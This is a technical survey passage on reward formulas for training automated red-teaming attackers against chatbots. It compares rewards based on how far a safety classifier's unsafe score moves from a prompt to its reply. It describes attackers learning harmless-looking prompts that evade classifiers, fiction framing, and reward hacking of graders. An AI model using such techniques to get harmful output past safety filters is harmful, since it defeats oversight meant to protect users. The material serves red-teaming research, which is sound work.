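# Rewarding the Change from Safe to Unsafe in Automated Red-Teaming

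## Automated red-teaming and the unsafe score it optimises

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before a hostile user does. To attack a chatbot, a tester usually writes a prompt and checks whether the reply contains something the developer wants the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime or abuse aimed at a group of people. Human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of prompts they write, so researchers have given part of the work to other language models, an approach called automated red-teaming.

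An attacking model needs a score for each attempt. The score usually comes from a safety classifier, another model that estimates how likely the chatbot's reply is to break a safety policy. The reward usually depends only on that final estimate. A less common method scores a text before and after a change and rewards the increase.

### One training round

An automated set-up has an attacker that writes or rewrites test prompts, a target model that is being tested, and the safety classifier. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) joined these parts into a loop that later systems still follow. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and the classifier scores the answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely in the next round.

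The target was a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker, a second copy of Gopher, wrote questions to open a conversation, and a smaller model scored each reply for offensiveness. Before the attacker was trained for this task, a simple instruction to list questions produced half a million of them, and 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

The adjustment step is reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, with no correct example to copy, and receives a numerical reward. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward prompts more probable. As a result, the attacker often settles on a single trick. Perez and colleagues limited this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. At the weakest penalty they tried, the share of offensive replies reached 42.3%, but 78% of the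 questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask mostly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question worked well.

### From text to an unsafe score

Many safety classifiers are themselves language models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a Meta model to read a list of forbidden categories followed by a conversation, and to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe". A language model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score and converts the raw scores into probabilities, so the probability at that first position works as a graded verdict. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the conversion for a classifier of this type:

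u = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Here z₁ is the raw score for "unsafe" and z₀ is the raw score for "safe". Raw scores of 2 and 1 give u = 0.73. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers for local language settings, computes the unsafe score from the one word the classifier outputs. If that word has probability p, the score is p when the word is "unsafe" and 1 − p when it is "safe".

The unsafe score u runs from 0 to 1 and measures the classifier's confidence that a text breaks the policy. It does not measure how much harm the text could do, so an obvious insult may well score higher than subtle dangerous advice. The score is also not necessarily a reliable probability. If it were, about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 would be unsafe, which developers need to check separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents the classifier LLaDA-Guard, checks this with measures such as the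 Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the true label of 0 or 1.

Texts that score at or above a chosen threshold count as unsafe. Wang and Li offer thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so a text with u = 0.4 counts as unsafe only at 0.3. Lower thresholds catch more harmful text but raise more false alarms. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for Bangla-language models, refuses prompts that score 0.43 or higher. Its developers chose that value on trial data to balance missed harmful prompts against false alarms, and they suggest 0.35 for users who want to miss fewer. *Safety Reconstructed* uses the conventional 0.5. The best threshold depends on how common unsafe text is in real use, which developers often do not know.

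The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes safety classifiers with a middle label, "controversial", and two modes. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Switching the largest classifier from strict to loose raised its F1 score, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, from 68.9 to 82.8 on the labelled prompts in ToxicChat, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on those in Aegis. Whether a text has changed from safe to unsafe therefore depends partly on whose definition of unsafe is used.

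### Scoring a prompt and scoring a reply

Inan and colleagues illustrate Llama Guard with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The classifier rates the user's message safe and the assistant's message unsafe. They treat classifying user messages and classifying assistant messages as separate tasks with separate instructions, because users generally ask for information and assistants provide it.

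Qwen3Guard's policy uses different criteria for user messages and model replies. It flags a user's message for raising a potentially harmful topic or trying to elicit an unsafe answer, and a model's reply for giving harmful information or advice. The category for attempts to override the model's instructions applies only to user messages. Under such a policy, a request for help with a crime gets a high unsafe score, and a polite refusal to help with the same crime gets a low one.

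A classifier also has to score replies in context. "Yes, that would work" is harmless or alarming depending on the question before it, and Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the preceding conversation had poor accuracy. But context can also distort a score. When they ran their own classifier on the attacker's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. A hostile human always spoke first in its training conversations, so it had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offence. Putting "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to the second turn, cut the flagged share by a factor of 3.5. Anyone who subtracts a prompt's score from a reply's score has to rule out this kind of artefact first, since position alone can create a gap.

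### Early rewards

An absolute reward uses only the final unsafe score. Perez and colleagues used

R = −log(1 − u)

where u is the score of the target's reply. The formula climbs steeply near the top. A score of 0.5 earns 0.69, a score of 0.9 earns 2.30 and a score of 0.99 earns 4.61, so the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth as much as the whole climb from 0 to 0.9. The attacker has reason to keep pushing long after a reply has crossed any sensible threshold. The prompt enters only as context for judging the reply, and its own unsafe score appears nowhere.

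A general score of this kind also ignores what the attacker set out to do. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave an OpenAI attacker thousands of specific goals and averaged two graders:

R = 0.5 × G + 0.5 × M

G is the probability that a language model answers "yes" to a question about the goal, such as whether the reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. M is the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The full reward multiplied this average by terms that rewarded staying close to an example attack, differing from earlier attempts, and being brief.

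Because the two scores are averaged, a reply with M = 1 and G = 0 still earns half the maximum reward. The attackers largely exploited this. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the version that made one attempt per goal succeeded 89% of the time by the moderation score, with a threshold of 0.5, but only 15% of the time by the goal-specific question. Versions that made a series of varied attempts fell to 3% on the goal-specific question. Many of the printed examples ask about crime in fiction, whatever the assigned goal was. Beutel and colleagues note that the two scores could be multiplied instead, so that a zero on either would make the reward zero. They also leave open the problem of reward hacking, where the attacker raises its reward by exploiting the grader without exposing a weakness in the target.

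### A training round in 2026

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, do multiply. Their Microsoft system, AdvGRPO, trains attackers of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen family. In each round the attacker receives a harmful objective from a public list, which serves as the seed, and a description of an attack strategy. It writes a prompt, GPT-4.1 answers, and GPT-4.1 in a second role rates the answer from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the objective (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

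R = a(c + d) / 200

For a refusal, a is near zero, and so is the reward. An answer with a = 10, c = 8 and d = 6 earns 0.7. The same formula can give 0.5 to a detailed, on-topic answer with no harmful content, so the reward doesn't measure only how unsafe an answer is. A second reward, with half the weight, rates the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the objective, use of the assigned strategy and coherence. Neither reward directly measures whether the prompt would pass as harmless.

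AdvGRPO then uses group-relative training, which compares each attempt with others at the same objective. In single-prompt training, the attacker makes eight attempts at each objective. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts receive a reward of 0.8 and six receive 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the successes have an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the successful prompts more probable and the others less probable. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that objective in that round. When there is more than one reward, AdvGRPO calculates an advantage for each and then combines them.

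Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing a harmful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it with a separate classifier rather than the training judge, which makes it less likely that the gains reflect only the training judge's quirks. On objectives held out from training, their 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 23.3% to 79.1% with a single prompt, and from 59.1% to 90.0% in conversations of up to five turns. The attacker also became repetitive, much as the 2022 attacker had. In the single-prompt samples they inspected, it almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

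Such percentages are hard to compare between studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that a success rate depends on the choice of harmful requests, the judge and the way of counting, and that published comparisons often mix rates that differ in these respects. The way of counting alone can make a large difference. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the success rate is 10% with one attempt per goal, but 65% when counting goals with at least one success in ten attempts. Beutel and colleagues averaged over ten attempts, whereas Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a report on OpenAI's large automated attacker, count a test case as broken once any attack on it succeeds.

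### The same reward for different failures

Suppose one prompt is an ordinary question with an unsafe score of 0.05, and the target's reply scores 0.95. A second prompt already contains a harmful passage, scores 0.95 itself, and asks the target to translate the passage or rewrite it as a list. That reply also scores 0.95. Both attempts earn 3.0 under the formula of Perez and colleagues, although in the second the target only returned harmful content that the user had supplied. A developer may still want the target to refuse the second request, but the exchange provides much less evidence about what harmful content the target will produce when the prompt doesn't contain it.

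GPT-Red's training on harmful requests also uses an absolute reward, based on how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. Wallace and colleagues had to add a filter that rejects attacks which already contain disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change.

The 2022 experiment shows a related drift in the prompts. As training raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% to 42.3%, the share of offensive questions rose from 2.3% to 18.9%. A simpler method, with no training, had a similar effect. It showed the attacker earlier questions, favouring those whose replies had scored high. Offensive replies rose to 7.7%, and the share of those replies that followed offensive questions grew from about a sixth to about a third. An offensive question differs from a passage for the target to copy, but both put some of the harm in the prompt, and an absolute reward makes no deduction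 for that.

Perez and colleagues calculated a number that separates the two cases, the gap between the reply's score and the question's. For each of their methods, they printed the exchange with the largest gap. In one of these, the question is what the chatbot's dream life looks like, and the chatbot answers with a line about having to kill the person asking. They used the gap to choose examples and never trained the attacker on it.

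## Ways to score the change from original to transformed

Perez and colleagues calculated the gap in score between a chatbot's reply and the question just before it. A tester who rewrites prompts can make other comparisons, because each rewrite yields up to four texts for the classifier to score: the original prompt p, the transformed prompt p′, the target's reply r to the original, and its reply r′ to the transformed prompt. Published rewards that subtract one unsafe score from another don't all use the same two texts. The designer of a reward also has to decide whether to subtract the two scores or combine them in another way.

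### Which two texts to compare

The cheapest comparison is between the two prompts:

u(p′) − u(p)

This prompt difference measures whether the classifier rates the rewrite as more harmful than the original request. It takes two classifier calls and no target queries. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* that scoring a prompt usually takes negligible resources compared with querying a large target. In one of their experiments, a search method scored a million candidate messages with the classifier but sent only 20,000 to the target chatbot.

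A prompt that looks harmful may not get a harmful reply. In four pools of messages, Lee and colleagues found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.46 between a message's offensiveness score and the score of the exchange it led to. These figures may overstate the link, because the second score covered both the message and the reply. With a chatbot that refuses openly harmful requests, the correlation could well be negative.

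*Adversarial Reframing* (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026) uses the prompt difference with its sign reversed. It defines a "reward safety gain" as the new prompt's safety score minus the old one's. If the safety score is 1 − u, the gain equals u(p) − u(p′), so it rewards a prompt that looks more harmless. Over a chain of rewrites, the gains add up to the last safety score minus the first, regardless of the scores in between. In the paper's worked example, the safety score rises from 0.05 to 0.80 in five steps, for a total gain of 0.75.

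A second comparison uses the target's two replies:

u(r′) − u(r)

This reply difference measures whether the rewrite made the target's behaviour worse. It takes two target queries, one for each prompt, but a tester can store the reply to the original and reuse it, so eight rewrites of one seed take nine queries instead of sixteen. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a single stored reply may be unrepresentative. Averaging over five replies to every prompt would raise the nine queries to 45.

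If the target refuses the seed, u(r) is close to zero and the reply difference is almost the same as an absolute reward. The two differ when the target already gives a harmful answer to the seed. If r scores 0.90 and r′ scores 0.95, the rewrite gets a reward of 0.05 instead of 0.95 because it contributed very little.

The remaining comparison is between a reply and the prompt that caused it:

u(r′) − u(p′)

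This score measures how much more unsafe the target's reply is than the prompt sent to it. It requires one query to the target. Because it doesn't use the original prompt, it also suits an attacker that writes prompts from scratch.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, train an attacker on this gap. The attacker converses with the target, and Llama Guard estimates the probability of "unsafe" twice per turn, first for the attacker's message given the conversation so far, then for the target's reply given the conversation including that message. The immediate reward is the reply's score minus the message's. Belaire and colleagues want to elicit harmful replies with messages that look harmless, because a safeguard is less likely to detect them. They report that rewarding the reply's score alone did not produce such messages.

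The attacker's total is the sum of these gaps over the conversation, with later turns counting for less. The gaps don't cancel the way gains from a chain of rewrites do, because each turn starts with a new message. If two messages score 0.10 and 0.20 and their replies score 0.50 and 0.90, the total before discounting is 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10.

The prompt difference and the reply difference each compare two texts of the same kind. The reply-minus-prompt gap compares a user's message with an assistant's, so part of the gap may arise because the classifier applies different criteria to the two roles.

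The three comparisons can disagree completely about the same attempt, as some invented scores show:

| Attempt | Prompts, p → p′ | Replies, r → r′ | Prompt difference | Reply difference | Reply minus its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milder wording, which the target answers | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.02 → 0.90 | −0.60 | +0.88 | +0.70 |
| A harmful passage added for the target to repeat | 0.10 → 0.95 | 0.02 → 0.95 | +0.85 | +0.93 | 0.00 |
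| A blunter wording, which the target refuses | 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.02 → 0.02 | +0.60 | 0.00 | −0.88 |

The prompt difference rewards the blunter request even though the target behaved well, and it penalizes the milder wording that exposed a real weakness. The reply difference distinguishes answers from refusals, but it gives the highest reward to the repeated passage. Only the reply-minus-prompt gap gives that attempt no reward.

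### Subtraction applied to single words

Belaire and colleagues use a further subtraction to find which parts of a message contributed to the reward. They blank out one token (a word or piece of a word), recalculate the reward, and subtract the result from the reward for the full message. Suppose a message scores 0.30 and its reply 0.90, so the reward is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If blanking one word lowers the message's score to 0.10 and leaves the reply's at 0.90, the reward without that word is 0.80, and the word's contribution is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The full formula also has a term for how closely the message follows the attacker's planned strategy.

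Blanking one token at a time can miss a meaning that either of two words can convey. In their example, "Mutiny the pirate and steal his ship", the hostile sense disappears only when both "Mutiny" and "steal" are blanked. So they also blank pairs of tokens and average the results for each token. They consider only the tokens that receive the most attention inside Llama Guard, to limit the number of combinations.

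Like a reply difference, this calculation compares a message with an altered version of it. But the altered message never goes to the target, which saves one target query for each blanked version. Because both halves of the subtraction use the same reply, the result measures the word's effect on the classifier's scores and doesn't show how the target would have replied without the word.

### Four ways to combine the two scores

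Whichever texts a tester compares, call the original's unsafe score u₀ and the transformed text's score u₁. For the reply-minus-prompt gap, the prompt counts as the original and the reply as the transformed text. The difference reward is

u₁ − u₀

The product reward multiplies the probability that the original is safe by the probability that the transformed text is unsafe:

(1 − u₀) × u₁

A gated reward pays only when the original meets a condition. A simple version pays u₁ if u₀ is below 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The log-odds difference subtracts the scores after converting them to another scale:

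log(u₁ / (1 − u₁)) − log(u₀ / (1 − u₀))

Three of the four are closely related. Let F be (1 − u₀) × u₁ and B be u₀ × (1 − u₁). The product reward is F, the difference reward equals F − B, and the log-odds difference equals log(F / B). These equalities hold whether or not the scores are accurate or independent. If the scores were accurate, independent probabilities, F would be the chance that the pair went from safe to unsafe, and B the chance that it went from unsafe to safe. But a text and its paraphrase share most of their content, so the classifier's errors on them are unlikely to be independent, and F and B are only rough guides to the true chances.

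*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) searches for a harmless prompt that the language model GPT-2 continues with toxic text. Its score adds log(1 − toxicity) for each prompt token and log(toxicity) for each output token. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours pairs in which every prompt token is harmless and every output token is toxic. The paper scores tokens separately because, when the objective included a full neural toxicity classifier, the search found texts that fooled the classifier.

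Their test of success is instead pass-or-fail. Every prompt token must have a toxicity below 0.01, and at least one output token must be above 0.5.

### Five pairs through the four formulas

The table below applies the formulas to five invented pairs, with the gate and the classifier's threshold both at 0.5.

| u₀ → u₁ | Flips at 0.5? | Difference | Product | Gated | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
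| 0.05 → 0.60 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 3.35 |
| 0.40 → 0.98 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 4.30 |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 → 0.95 | No, unsafe from the start | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.54 |
| 0.001 → 0.20 | No, safe throughout | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.52 |

Subtraction gives a reward of 0.35 to the pair that goes from 0.60 to 0.95, although the classifier had already flagged the original. The pair that goes from 0.45 to 0.55 gets only 0.10, although it flips from safe to unsafe. The reward depends only on how far the score moves, not on whether it crosses the threshold. A tester who wants to find flips would rank the second pair higher.

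The product has the same fault in a milder form, scoring the two pairs 0.38 and 0.30. It lowers a pair's score when the original looks unsafe, but a pair whose original scores 0.60 still keeps 40% of its transformed score. Only the gate ranks the two pairs in the order the tester wants.

Giving the original's score more weight doesn't solve the problem either. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for testing image generators and chatbots, describes an objective that adds the output's unsafe score to 1 minus the prompt's toxicity, each with its own weight. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, this is a weighted subtraction, u₁ − w × u₀. For the pair 0.45 → 0.55 to score higher than 0.60 → 0.95, w has to exceed 2.67. At that weight, the subtraction gives a negative score to the pair 0.40 → 0.98, which is a large and obvious flip.

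Mehrabi and colleagues also take the two scores from different classifiers. For images, the output score is the sum of two image classifiers' probabilities and can reach 2, while the prompt score comes from a text-toxicity service and has a maximum of 1. The weights therefore have to adjust for the difference in scale as well as set the relative importance of the two scores.

The formulas also differ in the reward they give an unchanged text. If u₁ equals u₀, the difference and the log-odds difference are both zero. The product is u₀ × (1 − u₀), which reaches 0.25 when the score is 0.5. The gated reward is the score itself, so an original at 0.45 gets 0.45 without any rewriting. A designer can fix this by keeping the gate and rewarding the difference instead, but then the pair 0.001 → 0.20, which never becomes unsafe, gets about 0.20, while the flip from 0.45 to 0.55 gets 0.10.

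Another option is to replace the decimal scores with yes-or-no labels. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) labels the attacker's query and the defender's reply as harmful or harmless, and uses a rule to set part of the reward from those labels. With labels of 0 and 1, the product is 1 for a flip and 0 for everything else, so the first three pairs in the table score 1 and the last two score 0. The difference gives the same results, except that a change from unsafe to safe scores −1. Every flip now scores higher than every non-flip, but a shift from 0.45 to 0.55, which could easily be noise, scores the same as one from 0.05 to 0.60. Labels also don't show whether a search is getting closer to the threshold until it crosses it.

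### Probability against log-odds

The log-odds difference is largest for the pair that goes from 0.001 to 0.20, although most testers would call both texts safe. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a score of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25. The rise from 0.001 to 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 250. The rise from 0.40 to 0.98 multiplies them by 73.5, even though the increase in probability is almost three times as large.

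Taking the logarithm gives a scale that is zero at a probability of 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. In Wang and Li's formula, the log-odds are z₁ − z₀, the raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe". The log-odds difference therefore measures how much the gap between the raw scores changed, before conversion to a probability shrinks differences near 0 and 1.

Equal steps in probability become very unequal on the log-odds scale. A rise of 0.10 adds 0.41 to the log-odds when it starts at 0.50, 2.50 at 0.89 and 4.72 at 0.001. The log-odds scale is steep near both 0 and 1, while the absolute reward of Perez and colleagues is steep only near 1.

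Log-odds can help a search when the probabilities are all very small. If every rewrite of a very safe prompt scores below 0.01, subtracting probabilities gives them all nearly the same reward. Log-odds would separate a rewrite at 0.008 from one at 0.001 by about 2.1, which could guide the search towards less safe texts. How much this helps depends on whether such small differences in the classifier's scores reflect real differences in safety.

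Another argument for the log-odds scale is that a difference on it is calculated in the same way as the weight of evidence in statistics, but the similarity is mostly formal. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives the standard definition of the weight of evidence for a hypothesis as the logarithm of the ratio of its odds after the evidence to its odds before. Both of those odds concern the same hypothesis, whereas whether an original text is unsafe is a separate question from whether its rewrite is, and the classifier hasn't received new evidence about either.

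Even where the interpretation fits, it depends on good probabilities. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains that figures of this kind represent evidence properly only if they are calibrated. For a safety classifier, this means that its scores match the true rates of unsafe text. Calibration is hard to check at a score of 0.001, because even 10,000 labelled texts with that score should contain only about ten unsafe ones. If the true rate were 0.0001, correcting the original's score would raise the reward for reaching 0.20 from 5.52 to 7.82, but would change the plain difference by less than 0.001.

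Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. The developer has to cap them, and the cap can change the ranking. If all scores below 0.01 count as 0.01, the pair 0.001 → 0.20 gets 3.21 instead of 5.52 and drops from first place to third. Subtracting probabilities needs no cap, always gives a result between −1 and 1, and is less sensitive to errors in very small scores, so it is the safer default unless the developer has checked the classifier's accuracy near 0 and 1.

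### How common plain subtraction is

Plain subtraction is uncommon in published red-teaming rewards, and no single paper seems to have introduced it. The clearest example is the reply-minus-prompt gap used by Belaire and colleagues. Sakib and colleagues subtract one prompt's score from another's in their definition, but their search algorithm keeps the candidate with the highest final safety score. Subtraction would select the same candidate, because all the candidates in a round come from the same previous prompt. The objective in *FLIRT* is equivalent to a weighted subtraction, although its main experiments use only the output's score. None of these systems trains an attacker on the reply difference.

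Absolute rewards are more common. *Active Attacks* (2025) uses a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic given the prompt, plus a penalty that keeps the prompts natural. *Red-Bandit* (2025) trains its attackers with a reward based on the safety of the prompt. Designers who want a harmless-looking starting point often make it a condition instead of subtracting its score. *GenBreak* (2025), which attacks image generators, adds a bonus equal to the image's toxicity only if the prompt and image both pass the filters. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies its condition before training, keeping only opening texts with an unsafe score below 0.5.

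### When the prompt's label sets the sign

A prompt's score can also decide whether a reward favours safe or unsafe replies. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, tested this idea on defenders, chatbots whose replies go through a safety classifier before the user sees them. If the classifier flags a reply, the user gets a refusal instead. Because classifiers are least reliable near their threshold, Ball and Haupt rewarded the chatbot for staying away from it:

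|u(r) − 0.5|

Under this distance reward, a clearly safe reply and a clearly unsafe one both earn close to 0.5. The safe reply reaches the user and the filter should catch the unsafe one. Their prompt-aware version replaces the absolute value with a sign taken from the prompt:

sign(u(p) − 0.5) × (u(r) − 0.5)

The sign is +1 if the classifier labels the prompt unsafe and −1 if safe. The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward for safer replies to safe prompts and for more unsafe replies to unsafe prompts. Rewarding unsafe replies was deliberate, since blatantly harmful replies should be easier to filter.

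Ball and Haupt trained four chatbots of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, a mix of ordinary instructions, harmful questions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). GPT-4.1 then graded what the user would see, from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A filtered reply automatically received the best harmfulness grade and the worst helpfulness grade.

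| Chatbot | Harmfulness: untrained | Distance reward | Prompt-aware reward | Helpfulness: untrained | Distance reward | Prompt-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 2.13 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.63 | 2.67 | 2.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.52 |

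The distance reward made all four chatbots less harmful, though the smallest did so by refusing almost everything. The prompt-aware reward made the three larger ones more harmful than before training, and it made all four less helpful. Each result comes from a single training run, but the direction is consistent across the larger models.

Ball and Haupt found two causes in the chatbots' replies. The first is that the prompt-aware reward discouraged refusals. If a chatbot refuses an unsafe prompt and its reply has an unsafe score of 0.02, the distance reward is 0.48, close to the maximum. The prompt-aware reward is −0.48 for the same refusal and +0.48 for a harmful reply that scores 0.98. The chatbots learned to give more explicit harmful answers, and the filter missed some of them. In one printed reply, the largest model cheerfully offers to help the user cheat in a mathematics exam.

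The second cause is that the filter blocked far more replies after training, and each blocked reply counted as unhelpful. The number of blocked replies rose from 33 to 305 for the largest model and from 88 to 360 for the 7-billion-parameter one. For the three larger models, helpfulness fell by about half a point on jailbreak prompts but stayed about the same or rose slightly on ordinary ones.

Much of this failure is specific to defenders, because more explicit harmful replies are bad in a deployed chatbot but are what an attacker wants. When a prompt looks safe, the formula also penalises the harmful reply that a tester hopes to find, since the reward is 0.5 − u(r). Reversing the sign would fix that case, but an attacker would then receive 0.48 for writing an openly harmful prompt and getting a firm refusal. A gate avoids this by giving no reward when the prompt is flagged.

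A gated reward changes abruptly at the threshold, as the prompt-aware reward does. With a reply at 0.90, the prompt-aware reward is −0.40 if the prompt scores 0.49 and +0.40 if it scores 0.51. For a transformed text at 0.95, the gated reward falls from 0.95 to 0 as the original's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, while the difference and product rewards change by about 0.02. A gate therefore ranks texts that flip from safe to unsafe above texts that were unsafe from the start, but small classifier errors near the threshold can decide whether the attacker receives any reward.

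## What the attacker learns from a difference reward

Including the original's score in the reward formula may not affect training, depending largely on who controls the original. In many systems, the tester supplies a fixed seed as the original and the attacker only rewrites it, so the formula subtracts the same number from the score of every rewrite of that seed. Group-relative training compares these rewrites with each other, so the shared number cancels out.

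### A fixed seed cancels out

Suppose a seed scores 0.2 and three rewrites of it score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The absolute rewards average 0.57 and the difference rewards average 0.37, but both sets have a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Rewrite's score | Absolute reward | Distance from average | Difference reward | Distance from average | Advantage under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.27 | 0.1 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
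| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.3 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.33 | 0.7 | +0.33 | +1.34 |

The advantages are identical, so the attacker receives the same update from both rewards. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on simulating online shoppers, proves the general result that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This applies to the prompt difference when the seed is fixed, and to the reply difference when the tester reuses one stored reply to the seed for the whole group.

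Some versions of group-relative training subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, as *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes. In these versions, the seed's score u₀ still cancels out of a difference reward but not out of a product reward. With a fixed seed, the product reward multiplies every rewrite's score by 1 − u₀, which is 0.8 for a seed that scores 0.2 and 0.1 for a seed that scores 0.9. The first seed therefore produces updates eight times as large as the second for the same set of rewrite scores.

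Other versions fall in between. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker against the safeguards of financial-services chatbots, with four goals per round and twelve attacks per goal. It adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing and drops groups whose rewards barely vary. Under that formula, a product reward would give the best rewrite in the table an advantage of 0.89 if the seed scored 0.2, and 0.27 if the seed scored 0.9. The difference reward would still give the same advantages as the absolute reward.

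The seed's score has little influence even without groups. The simplest reinforcement-learning update multiplies the reward by the direction in parameter space that makes a sampled text more probable. These directions average to zero over everything the attacker might write, because raising the probability of one text lowers the probability of others. Subtracting a constant from the reward, such as the score of a given seed, therefore doesn't change the expected update. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this standard result in its analysis.

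Subtracting the seed score changes how noisy each update is. With absolute rewards of 0.3 to 0.9, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled rewrite, including the worst one, and it takes many samples for the better rewrites to become more likely than the others. Subtracting a seed score of 0.2 makes those pushes smaller, while subtracting 0.95 would push every rewrite down. It is usually better to subtract the average score of the rewrites, as group-relative training already does.

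### When the original's score does matter

The result changes when the attacker writes the original, as it does with the reply-minus-prompt gap. The original is then the attacker's own prompt, so its score varies between attempts. Suppose one prompt scores 0.1 and gets a reply that scores 0.8, while another scores 0.7 and gets a reply that scores 0.9. An absolute reward favours the second attempt, but the gap favours the first, by 0.7 to 0.2, so the attacker learns to write prompts that look safer. Belaire and colleagues, who train on this gap, found that training with stronger safety classifiers generally produced more capable attackers.

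A system can start from fixed seeds and still belong in this category. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the attacker revises a seed, but the comparison of query and reply doesn't use the seed's label.

Subtraction also matters for comparing or selecting seeds. If one rewrite takes a seed from 0.85 to 0.95 and another takes a different seed from 0.05 to 0.75, the first pair scores higher under an absolute reward and the second scores higher under a difference reward. Under the absolute reward, an attacker that can choose its seeds would learn to pick ones that already look unsafe. A tester who reports only the highest-scoring pairs would select the same kind of seed.

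Some training methods compare each reward with an average over the whole batch. Suppose one seed scores 0.05 and its rewrites score 0.15 and 0.35, while another seed scores 0.80 and its rewrites score 0.75 and 0.85. The absolute rewards average 0.525, so both rewrites of the second seed are above average, although one of them made the text safer. The difference rewards are 0.10, 0.30, −0.05 and 0.05, with an average of 0.10, so only the rewrite that gained 0.30 is above average. With enough rewrites of each seed, the two rewards would still lead to nearly the same expected update, but in a small batch, subtracting the seed's score removes much of the noise from mixing easy and hard seeds.

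Clipping and gating also make what the attacker learns depend on the seed's score. If a designer replaces negative differences with zero, a seed at 0.4 with rewrites at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 earns rewards of 0, 0 and 0.5, so the reward no longer distinguishes the first two rewrites. With a seed at 0.05, the same rewrites would earn 0.05, 0.25 and 0.85. A gate on a fixed seed sets the whole group's rewards to zero if the seed fails it, so the attacker learns nothing from that seed.

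### Noise from a second sample

With a reply difference, storing one reply to the original makes its score a constant, so any error in it cancels within the group. Drawing a new reply to the original for every rewrite may seem more careful, but it adds noise. For any two random quantities A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A and B tend to be high or low together. If both replies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and vary independently, the variance of the difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 0.28, about 40% more than that of either score alone.

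One unlucky sample can affect the whole group. In the invented example below, the target refuses the seed almost every time but complies once when the tester samples again.

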